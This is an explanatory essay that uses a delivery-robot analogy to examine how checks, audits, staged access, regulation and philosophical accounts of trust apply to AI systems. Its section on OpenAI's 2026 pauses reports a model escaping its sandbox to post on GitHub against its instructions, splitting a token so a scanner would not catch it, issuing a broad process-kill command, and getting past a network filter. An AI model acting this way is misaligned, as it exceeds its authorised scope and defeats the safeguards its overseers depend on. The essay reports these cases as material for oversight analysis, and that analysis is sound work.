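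The most promising methods make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them decide before they see the machine's advice. These methods, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, reduce reliance on wrong advice, but people like them less and find them less useful. In the research cited by *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they trusted and preferred least. A building manager who chose a screening system by asking the guards which one they liked could easily pick the worse one.

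Requiring people to check a machine's work does not remove the temptation to skip checking. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI system for reviewing scientific literature that makes users verify its work. After a short session, 22 of 63 users said they would accept its summaries without further checks, even though trust received the lowest average rating of anything measured. This was only what people said they would do, but it shows that a large minority can trust a system too much even when average trust is low.

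Advice can also discourage people from admitting they are unsure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could get AI advice were less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong. Offering money for correct answers made them ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people without AI. A guard's equivalent of "I don't know" is to keep the robot in the lobby and ask the customer to come down.

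## How long does a passed check last, and what revokes it?

A guard who searches a delivery robot and lets it upstairs will probably see it again the next day and have to decide whether the earlier checks still count. That depends on what each check examined and how quickly that can change.

A passed search is valid for the shortest time. After the bomb threat at Oregon State University, a dog cleared all 75 delivery robots in one afternoon, but each robot's result was out of date as soon as somebody opened its lid to load the next order.

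A software test covers one version. Suppose a robot encounters 50 doors a day and its maker updates it every 30 days. Each version then encounters only 1,500 doors, so by the rule of three even a perfect record can't bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 1 in 500. A fleet of 100 robots running the same version could lower the bound to 1 in 50,000, but only just before the next update.

An audit covers one model, used in particular ways. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI systems automating research. The review limited this criticism to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), about AI agents inside four large developers, has an assessment window of exactly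 one month.

The setting matters as well as the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A pass on such a test is little evidence of how the model will behave once somebody connects it to a robot's motors or leaves it to run software for days.

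### When to check again

Some risks grow gradually. Suppose a check leaves a probability P₀ that an intruder controls the robot, and in any week there is a probability h that an intruder takes over a robot that was clean. After t weeks without another check, the risk is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − P₀) × (1 − h)^t

If P₀ is 1 in 10,000 and h is 1 in 20,000 per week, both invented figures, the risk doubles in two weeks and reaches about 1 in 370 after a year. A building manager who will accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 would need to repeat the check every 18 weeks.

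An expiry date suits this kind of risk, but it does not protect against an update that reaches the whole fleet overnight. Sudden changes call for a new check when they happen, even if the certificate has not expired.

| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the compartment or leaves the robot unattended | The payload may have changed | Search |
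| The maker updates the software or retrains the model | The tests covered another version | Attestation, reliability tests, audit |
| A new company or person takes control | The background checks covered someone else | Vetting |
| The robot gets a new task, building or tool | It will meet situations that testers left out | Tests and audit in the new setting |
| The system becomes more capable | The old safeguards may be too weak | Tests of its abilities and safeguards |
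| An incident happens, or researchers find a flaw | A check missed something | That check, improved, on every copy |

Some developers have written such triggers into their own rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for any model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model could create new routes, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

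Repeating every check after every update would be expensive, so makers have an incentive to argue that a change is too small to matter. That argument works better for some machines than for others. NASA qualifies an unchanged spacecraft design only once, however many copies it builds. With a learned model, retraining on one task can alter behaviour on another, so it is hard to show that a change affects only one part. Under one readiness scale for machine learning, a system drops from level 9, the highest, to level 7 if its developers change anything in response to monitoring or users' feedback.

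Authorities sometimes continue to honour a passed check after changing their minds about the risk. The FCC, for example, let already authorised foreign robots stay on sale.

### Access in stages

A guard can widen a robot's access step by step, rather than limiting it to the lobby or opening the whole building at once. Space engineers have taken this gradual approach for years, because they cannot fully reproduce the conditions of space on the ground and mistakes in orbit are expensive.

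*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes how NASA introduced AEGIS, software that lets a Mars rover choose what to photograph. Engineers sent it to Opportunity in December 2009, after the rover's main mission had ended and the team was more willing to take risks. At first the software worked out what it would do without doing it. As the team's confidence grew, they let it carry out more of the planning steps before letting it take pictures. AEGIS later went into routine use on Curiosity and became part of Perseverance's main mission.

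The office could copy this by extending the robot's access in stages. In the first week the robot would wait in the lobby and report the route it would have taken. In the second it would go upstairs with an escort, and in the third it would go alone, but only to the sixth floor and only in office hours. Each stage exposes honest mistakes while they can do little harm, though good behaviour under escort is weak evidence of what the robot will do alone.

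Hobbs and colleagues, from the US Air Force, NASA and other organisations, proposed nine Trust Readiness Levels to measure this kind of progress. At level 1, the designer finds the system's planned performance acceptable. Levels 2 to 4 add the designer's understanding of the system and then testers' judgement. At level 5, an operator finds its performance acceptable and understandable in a simulated environment. Levels 6 to 8 extend this to real operations and more varied tasks. At level 9, the whole community of operators accepts and understands the system across many conditions, including ones known to cause errors.

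Going beyond level 5 requires direct evaluation with operators. The designer of a delivery robot knows why it stops at a half-open door, so the designer's satisfaction is weak evidence that a guard on a night shift will understand it. Operators may also refuse a system that engineers consider ready. In a study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, a pilot said that pilots would probably switch an automated system off after one mistake.

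The top of the scale is less convincing, because one stubborn guard could keep an excellent robot at level 8 and overtrusting guards could lift a poor one to level 9. Such overtrust is plausible, since all 26 people in the Georgia Tech evacuation experiment followed their robot. Hobbs and colleagues anticipate this problem by grading the technology on a separate nine-level scale and treating high trust in an immature system as overconfidence. But the technology scale's software requirement at level 7 repeats level 3's word for word and is less strict than level 6's, which looks like a copying error. The trust scale also has no rule for moving a system back down after an update or an accident.

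Nobody appears to have published a report of using the trust scale on a real mission, so for now it is more useful as a list of people to consult than as a way to measure trust. The paper applies the scale only to a hypothetical satellite that learns to dock with another, and includes a request for reports of any use, "whether successful or problematic".

### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

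On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

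Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that employees had tried to play all of the video but had connection problems, and that they had not told the officials about the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

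In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the driving fault by changing how their software responds after a crash, but no update could fix the problem with disclosure. The DMV relies heavily on companies' own accounts of their crashes, so if Cruise had left the worst part out of one, officials had reason to doubt the others. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California.

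### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A developer can also withdraw a system from its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods, which the company tested internally under monitoring. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, although the task's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, but after an hour this one found a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and posted its results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running.

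OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such failures. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

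The new check was sensible but narrow. The replay used a small set of known failures, the kind new safeguards are most likely to catch, and OpenAI gave no catch rate. One "low-severity" miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system for misalignment.

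A test can itself cause harm. During a cybersecurity evaluation that July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September it paused further training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so its approval of one version did not carry over to the next. Holding back a new model is easier than withdrawing one that customers already depend on.

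### Who decides?

OpenAI could pause its long-running model at once because it didn't need anyone's permission, and it could resume without permission too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI's employees decided how to test and supervise an unreleased model, and how soon to resume after only a partial fix. Employees know the system best, but their company has the most to lose from a long pause.

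A regulator can stop a company that wants to continue. The DMV could stop Cruise because Cruise needed its permit to operate, but American AI developers need no comparable permit to train a model or use it internally. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit is usually much slower than a suspension. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The audits should reveal more, but they don't give officials a permit to suspend.

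A third possibility is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pledged to admit them, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic now has a team in place, while OpenAI has signed agreements for a narrower arrangement.

Anthropic announced its embedded team on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged conversations, and usually cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic can remove material in a few agreed categories from the team's reports but cannot block publication. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. METR's list of publications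 up to 5 November does not identify any as the embedded team's work.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR, which is so far the only one in the highest of its three tiers. Those in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators have published an open letter opposing such ties.

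Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice. His objection is fair if anyone treats METR's reports as covering the whole company, but six people can still investigate a few serious questions well.

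OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* outlines a planned six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

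This falls short of what Altman promised, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve team members and choose which employees they may speak to. Those limits matter most if someone at OpenAI wants to hide a problem. Apollo has some protection, because OpenAI cannot demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly what it could not examine.

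Under the terms announced so far, both companies' evaluators can investigate and publish, but the companies decide whether to pause or release a model. If METR's team concluded that a Claude model was unsafe, it could tell the public, but Anthropic would still decide whether to withdraw the model.

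## When do checks amount to trust rather than risk management?

Embedded evaluators, permits and repeat searches are all forms of monitoring, and people tend to monitor more closely when they have less trust. It is therefore unclear whether checks, however good, ever amount to trust.

Suppose the delivery robot in the lobby has passed every check. The guard has found only lunch in its compartment, attestation has confirmed its software, and the company's employees have cleared their background checks. Testers have seen no failure in 3,000 door trials, and auditors have found no hidden aim. After a year of daily visits, the guard lets the robot go up to the sixth floor alone. Whether the guard now trusts it depends on what trust is, and philosophers and social scientists have defended very different views of that.

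### Trust as a justified expectation

The simplest view treats trust as an estimate of probability. In his 1988 essay "Can We Trust Trust?", the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that trusting people means thinking it likely enough that they will do a certain thing, when we must act before we can monitor them. The threshold depends partly on what we stand to lose. On this view, the guard trusts the robot if the checks and the year of good conduct have raised the guard's estimate past that threshold, and better checks make the trust better founded.

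Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people always trust an AI system to keep to some particular "contract", whether explicit or implicit. A person trusts the system to keep a contract if they believe it can and they accept being vulnerable to what it does. The robot's contracts might include delivering lunch, staying out of private offices and recording nothing. The guard has good evidence on the first two but may have none on the third, because an audit for unintended aims would not flag recording that the maker intended.

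In their terms, trust is warranted if the system's real ability to keep the contract causes it. They propose testing this by measuring someone's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If somebody secretly gave the robot bad software and it began blundering into offices, a guard whose trust was warranted would become wary. If the guard kept opening the door because of the friendly logo, that trust was never warranted, even while the robot was behaving well.

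This is a demanding standard for anyone who relies on test results. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on such results as trust "in the evaluation scheme". That trust is warranted only if a system that could not keep the contract would fail the tests. If a robot recognises every test, its results would look the same whatever its aims were, so a change in its aims could not affect the guard's trust. That trust would be unwarranted even if the robot were harmless.

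The usual objection to Gambetta's view is that it describes reliance rather than trust, since it would also cover a person's expectation that an alarm clock will ring. The philosopher Karen Jones calls such theories "risk-assessment views", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that they do not try to distinguish trust from reliance. A defender can reply that the guard only has to decide whether to open the door, and does not need the distinction for that. The robot's motives still matter as evidence of how it will behave. If it waits at doors only because somebody is watching, the guard should expect it to behave worse upstairs when unobserved.

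That reply works for prediction, but Jacovi and colleagues do not base their case on it. They reserve the word "trust" for machines to which people attribute intent and call everything else reliance, although they also hold that AI has no real intent. Oddly, this means that two guards could have the same evidence and open the same door, but only the one who imagined that the robot wanted to deliver lunch would trust it.

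### Trust as reliance on goodwill

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their goodwill. Suppose a poisoner has tampered with food in the local shops. Shoppers who no longer trust one another may still rely on one another not to poison the food, because the new security guards will frighten off any poisoner. Baier therefore called trust "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Only someone who trusted another person can be betrayed by them, since mere reliance can only end in disappointment.

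She also held that trusting someone involves giving them discretion. One reader objected that a child sent to post a letter has none. Baier answered that officials in Washington had sealed the letterboxes on Inauguration Day, and that a parent trusts the child to do something sensible if that happens, such as bringing the letter home. The delivery robot would face a similar choice if it reached the sixth floor during a fire drill and found nobody there. It could wait, go back down, or look for the customer in the stairwell among the people trying to get out.

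Performance checks have trouble establishing trust because proof, run-time monitoring and testing all need a specification to check against, as Abeywickrama and colleagues point out, and nobody can specify a response to every surprise. In *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures, Baier (1991) discussed a mother who could be counted on to attack anyone who endangered her child, "like a mother cat, or a well-programmed robot", and argued that such dependability is not yet trustworthiness. To trust someone is to let them decide how best to look after one's welfare, and to wait a while before asking them to account for what they did.

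An alignment audit comes closer to establishing trust than a reliability test does. If the goal that best explains the robot's behaviour takes account of the people around it, even in situations nobody rehearsed, the auditor has found a partial substitute for goodwill. Jones argued in a 1996 paper that people who trust expect goodwill and also expect the other party to be moved by the thought that they are counting on it. A tester could tell the robot that one customer is diabetic and must eat by noon, and see whether it goes to that customer first. But the maker might have trained this response because considerate robots sell well, and the test would not distinguish that from concern for the customer.

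It is also hard to say what an auditor should look for. People trust strangers without assuming much goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones later gave up her own goodwill theory. Goodwill in the sense of friendly feeling is too narrow to cover every case of trust, but she wrote that broadening it to include any positive motive makes it "a meaningless catchall".

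The political scientist Russell Hardin proposed a motive that is easier to check. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argues that people are trustworthy when they want a relationship to continue and therefore treat the other person's interests as partly their own. A building manager can find out whether the robot's maker wants the contract renewed and how much it would lose in a scandal. These incentives give the manager a reason for confidence in the company without requiring an opinion about its feelings.

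The weakness of Hardin's account is that it requires the company to protect only those interests whose neglect the customer would notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. As long as they don't find out, Hardin would have to call him trustworthy. A robot maker could likewise be punctual, polite and careful with the lifts while secretly selling video of the offices. Baier describes both cases better, because the danger she associates with trust is harm that the other party has disguised.

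### Trusting the people behind the robot

In "In AI We Trust" (2020), the ethicist Mark Ryan argued that AI cannot be trusted on the main accounts of trust. It has no emotions, so it cannot bear goodwill, and nobody can hold it responsible, so it cannot have the obligations that some philosophers consider essential to trust. AI does meet the conditions of accounts like Gambetta's, but Ryan thinks those accounts describe reliance rather than trust. He worries that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the people who build and use it.

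On this view the guard relies on the robot and may trust the company. Reliance doesn't require certainty, since to rely on something, as the philosopher Richard Holton says in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is only to plan around the supposition that it will happen. Baier counts firms among the parties people can trust, so on her account the guard could trust a company. Jacovi and colleagues partly agree with Ryan. When trust in an AI system comes from trust in its developer, they describe it as trust between people "by proxy" and leave it out of their model.

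The Cruise case fits Ryan's view well. California's regulators could regain confidence in the car by retesting it, but they needed reasons to believe what Cruise told them before they could have confidence in the company again.

But a guard who trusts the company still has to decide whether to trust the robot. The company's engineers may be honest and competent and still not know what their training process has taught it, in which case their honesty helps only in that they will say so. The guard may also not know whom to trust, since the robot's good conduct depends on a sender, a software team, a chip supplier and several auditors, most of them strangers. Ryan is right that responsibility should stay with these people, but that does not settle how much confidence to have in a machine whose behaviour none of them fully chose.

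### Trust as no longer asking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks people can trust objects. In "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude" (2022), he gives the example of a climber who trusts a rope, relying on it without wondering whether it will hold. Trust in this sense is a disposition to stop checking and deliberating, though the climber would start wondering again if a strand frayed. Nguyen argues that people need this attitude because they have limited time and attention and depend on far more things than they could examine.

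After a year of uneventful deliveries, the guard may wave the robot through without thinking about it. Nguyen counts this as trust. On that view, a guard who still calculated the risk every morning would not trust the robot, however low the risk was. Baier takes a similar view when she calls trust "an alternative to vigilance", but she is writing about trust in people.

Nguyen also explains how an object can seem to betray someone. People who trust a thing make it part of how they act, as they do with their own memory, and when it fails they feel let down by a part of themselves. This explanation fits the rope, but it fits the robot less well, because the guard acts through the scanner rather than the robot. If the scanner turned out to have been broken for months, the guard might feel betrayed in this way. The customer upstairs, who has planned every lunch break around the robot, might feel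 the same about a missed delivery.

Nguyen's account of trust could also describe complacency. In the Georgia Tech evacuation experiment, people followed a robot guide away from an exit they knew, apparently without much questioning. This example is compatible with his account, because he does not claim that such trust is always wise. He warns of a kind of gullibility in which people build outside resources into their lives too quickly. The purpose of checks is then to help people decide what they can safely stop thinking about, although an attacker would also benefit from knowing what a guard no longer thinks about.

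### When is a search worth its cost?

A risk manager can decide when to stop checking without a theory of trust. A search is worth making if

p × L × d > c

where p is the probability that the robot carries a bomb, L is the loss if the bomb goes off, d is the share of bombs the search detects, and c is the cost of the search. The left side is the average loss the search prevents, assuming that finding a bomb prevents all the damage. With a $20 search, a $10 million loss and 90% detection, searching stops paying when

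p < 20 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.9)

or about 2 in a million. These figures are invented.

If one robot in 100,000 carries a bomb, the first search prevents an average loss of $90 and is well worth its $20 cost. A robot that passes has about a one in a million chance of carrying a bomb. A second, independent search would also cost $20 but prevent an average loss of only $9, so the guard should let the robot in.

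False alarms make searching harder to justify. If 2% of harmless robots set off an alarm and each alarm costs $1,000 to resolve, the average search costs about $20 more, and the share of harmful robots needed to make searching worthwhile rises to about 4 in a million.

The rule also treats p as fixed, but attackers may notice when searches stop. Suppose an attacker gains G from a successful attack and loses F if caught, and the guard searches a random share s of robots. On average the attack doesn't pay if

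s > G ÷ (d × (G + F))

If attackers would lose nine times as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, searching just over one robot in nine is enough to deter them. This works only on attackers who weigh the loss against the gain. Those who do not expect to be caught, or do not mind, would need a different response.

Gambetta could call it trust when the guard stops searching at a 2 in a million chance of a bomb, since the guard accepts a risk because the danger seems unlikely enough. But under the same rule, the guard would also stop in cases where the robot seems much more dangerous. If a search cost $2,000, the guard would stop at about one in 4,500. If the building received all deliveries in a reinforced room, so that a bomb would do only $10,000 of damage, a $20 search would stop being worthwhile at about one in 450. The guard would then wave through robots with a one in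 500 chance of carrying a bomb, which nobody would call trust.

Whether a guard trusts a robot depends on why the guard stops searching it. Stopping because the robot is probably harmless fits the definition of trust as accepting vulnerability based on a positive expectation. It is only risk management if the guard stops because searches are expensive or a bomb would do little damage.

If searching were free, the rule would recommend a search every time, because p is never quite zero. But someone who trusts a colleague would not go through her bag even then, and might think it an insult to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who decline to monitor others out of respect. It is hard to see how a search could insult a robot, which gives some support to Ryan, though a search could still offend the customer who ordered the lunch.

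### Does the EU AI Act regulate trust or risk?

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, partly to promote what it calls trustworthy AI. The law bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of those systems will have to identify hazards, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Providers of many kinds of high-risk system may carry out the required assessment themselves.

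In "Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act", Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, confused the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they doubted that the law would reliably produce trust among citizens. They also warned that people's trust might not match how trustworthy the systems were.

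Someone who accepts Gambetta's view may not see the mistake, since his threshold roughly describes an acceptable risk. Jacovi and colleagues even treat the requirements in the EU's earlier ethics guidelines, such as privacy, transparency and human oversight, as contracts that AI systems might keep. Making such contracts explicit is useful because customers no longer have to guess what a company has promised.

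The charge is strongest on who sets the threshold. In Gambetta's account, the threshold belongs to the person who is vulnerable. Under the Act, the provider first judges what risk is acceptable, but the guard and the people on the sixth floor bear that risk, and they may have more to lose or doubt the provider's evidence. The law can reasonably require evidence, records and penalties, and penalties may give a company the kind of interest Hardin wanted. But meeting these requirements shows that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and officials would be more accurate to call it that than to call it trustworthy.

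### What "zero trust" leaves to trust

Some computer security specialists have tried to do without trust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described this approach in its 2020 Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*. Many organisations used to give broad access to anyone inside their network. In a zero trust system, a person or device gets no access merely for being inside the network or belonging to the organisation. The system decides on each request separately, grants only the access the task requires, and keeps monitoring the device.

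NIST compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers who have cleared the security checkpoint mingle freely near the gates. It calls this area an "implicit trust zone" and advises making such zones as small as possible. In a zero trust office, the robot would have to present its credentials, and perhaps fresh attestation, at the lift and at every door on the sixth floor as well as in the lobby. Its permission to be upstairs would end with the delivery.

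Despite the name "zero trust", the NIST document includes a "trust algorithm", the procedure for weighing the evidence and deciding whether to grant access. A zero trust system removes the trust that a device inherits from its location or owner. In Gambetta's sense, the robot could still be trusted separately at each door. In Baier's sense it hardly could, because it would have almost no discretion. If the usual lift broke down, the robot could take another only if somebody had written a policy allowing it.

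The name "zero trust" is a little misleading, because the approach also moves trust to the people who write the policies and run the computer that applies them. NIST lists tampering with this computer among the threats to the system. Administrators can log and review one another's changes, but at any moment the building depends on some people and programs that nobody is checking. This is worthwhile for a door controller, since watching a few administrators closely is easier than watching every device.

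### Why "trust but verify" is difficult with weapons

Ronald Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" when discussing nuclear arms treaties. Heather Roff and David Danks used it in the title of a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons. They argue that it is harder to follow than it sounds.

Roff and Danks distinguish trust based on predictability, which a soldier can have in a rifle, from a deeper kind based on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions, which soldiers develop in one another. Testing can support the first kind. But autonomy is meant to let a weapon respond to situations its designers did not foresee, and its operators will often be unable to predict what it will do in them. Soldiers would therefore need the deeper kind of trust. Roff and Danks argue that the way armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons gives soldiers no opportunity to develop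 it, and they discuss three changes that might help.

In their review of research on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis describe trust as a choice between seeing the weapon as a tool and seeing it as a moral agent. Reliability and predictability are enough for people who see it as a tool, but the threshold is higher for those who see it as a moral agent. Roff and Danks show that a commander cannot simply choose the easier standard, because a weapon predictable enough to count as a tool may have little of the autonomy that made it attractive.

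One option is to give weapons less autonomy. The US directive on autonomous weapons already requires them to stay within the time and area that the commander intended, which leaves less for soldiers to predict. This is risk management, and it is the better choice for now because nobody has a dependable way to verify a weapon's values. But Cools and Maathuis count constant monitoring and overriding as signs of too little trust, and an operator who has to approve every move loses much of the speed the weapon was meant to provide.

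Training soldiers alongside the weapon may not solve the problem either. They could spend months learning how it tends to behave, and then a software update could make that knowledge out of date. Civilians near the target are vulnerable to the weapon whether or not anyone trusts it, and they have no say in how much risk is acceptable.

### What would show that the guard trusts the robot?

The four views differ on whether trust requires less monitoring by the guard, whether it requires more discretion, and whether the guard could feel betrayed if something went wrong.

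| View | Does trust require less monitoring? | Does it require discretion? | Can failure be a betrayal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetta | No, as long as the guard would expect good behaviour without it | No | The view does not need the idea |
| Baier | Yes, beyond some point | Yes | Yes, by anyone who can have goodwill |
| Ryan | Only of the people | Only for the people | Yes, by the people but not by the robot |
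| Nguyen | Yes, because the guard has stopped asking | No, since a rope has none | Yes, even by an object |

Monitoring is the easiest of these to observe. OpenAI, for example, restored limited access to its long-running model only under closer monitoring. It may have had good reason to do so, but on Baier's or Nguyen's view it was managing a risk. If a building manager removed the camera outside the sixth-floor kitchen because the robot had never gone astray, that would be closer to trust. If the manager removed it to save money, the guard would watch the robot less but wouldn't trust it any more than before.

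Some monitoring may be compatible with trust. Under Baier's test, a trust relationship is morally sound if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. The building's staff could tell the robot's maker that they search one robot in nine at random, and the searches would still work. A hidden camera that works only because the robot does not know about it would fail the test, as would a maker's reliance on customers not knowing what its robots record. Baier allows exceptions, since people can accept that police work depends partly on fear. She also warns that trust is "a fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected, so a manager who keeps asking whether a supplier is honest may damage a sound relationship.

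An observer can learn more from how much discretion a guard gives the robot than from how much the guard monitors it, because discretion shows what the guard is willing to leave to the robot. An office that let the robot choose its own route, or decide what to do with an unclaimed lunch, would be giving it more discretion, as NASA did with its rover software. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls therapeutic trust. There is no reason to expect a guard's trust to make a delivery robot more careful in the same way, although it might have that effect on the maker's employees.

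People's reactions to failure are harder to interpret, since people can feel betrayed even by a simple machine such as a printer. One way to interpret them is to ask what would put things right. If the robot took a wrong turn because of a faulty map, the guard would want a new map and a few test runs. But if the maker had known for months that its robots filmed the offices, the guard would want an explanation, an apology and perhaps a different supplier, as well as a software update to stop the filming.
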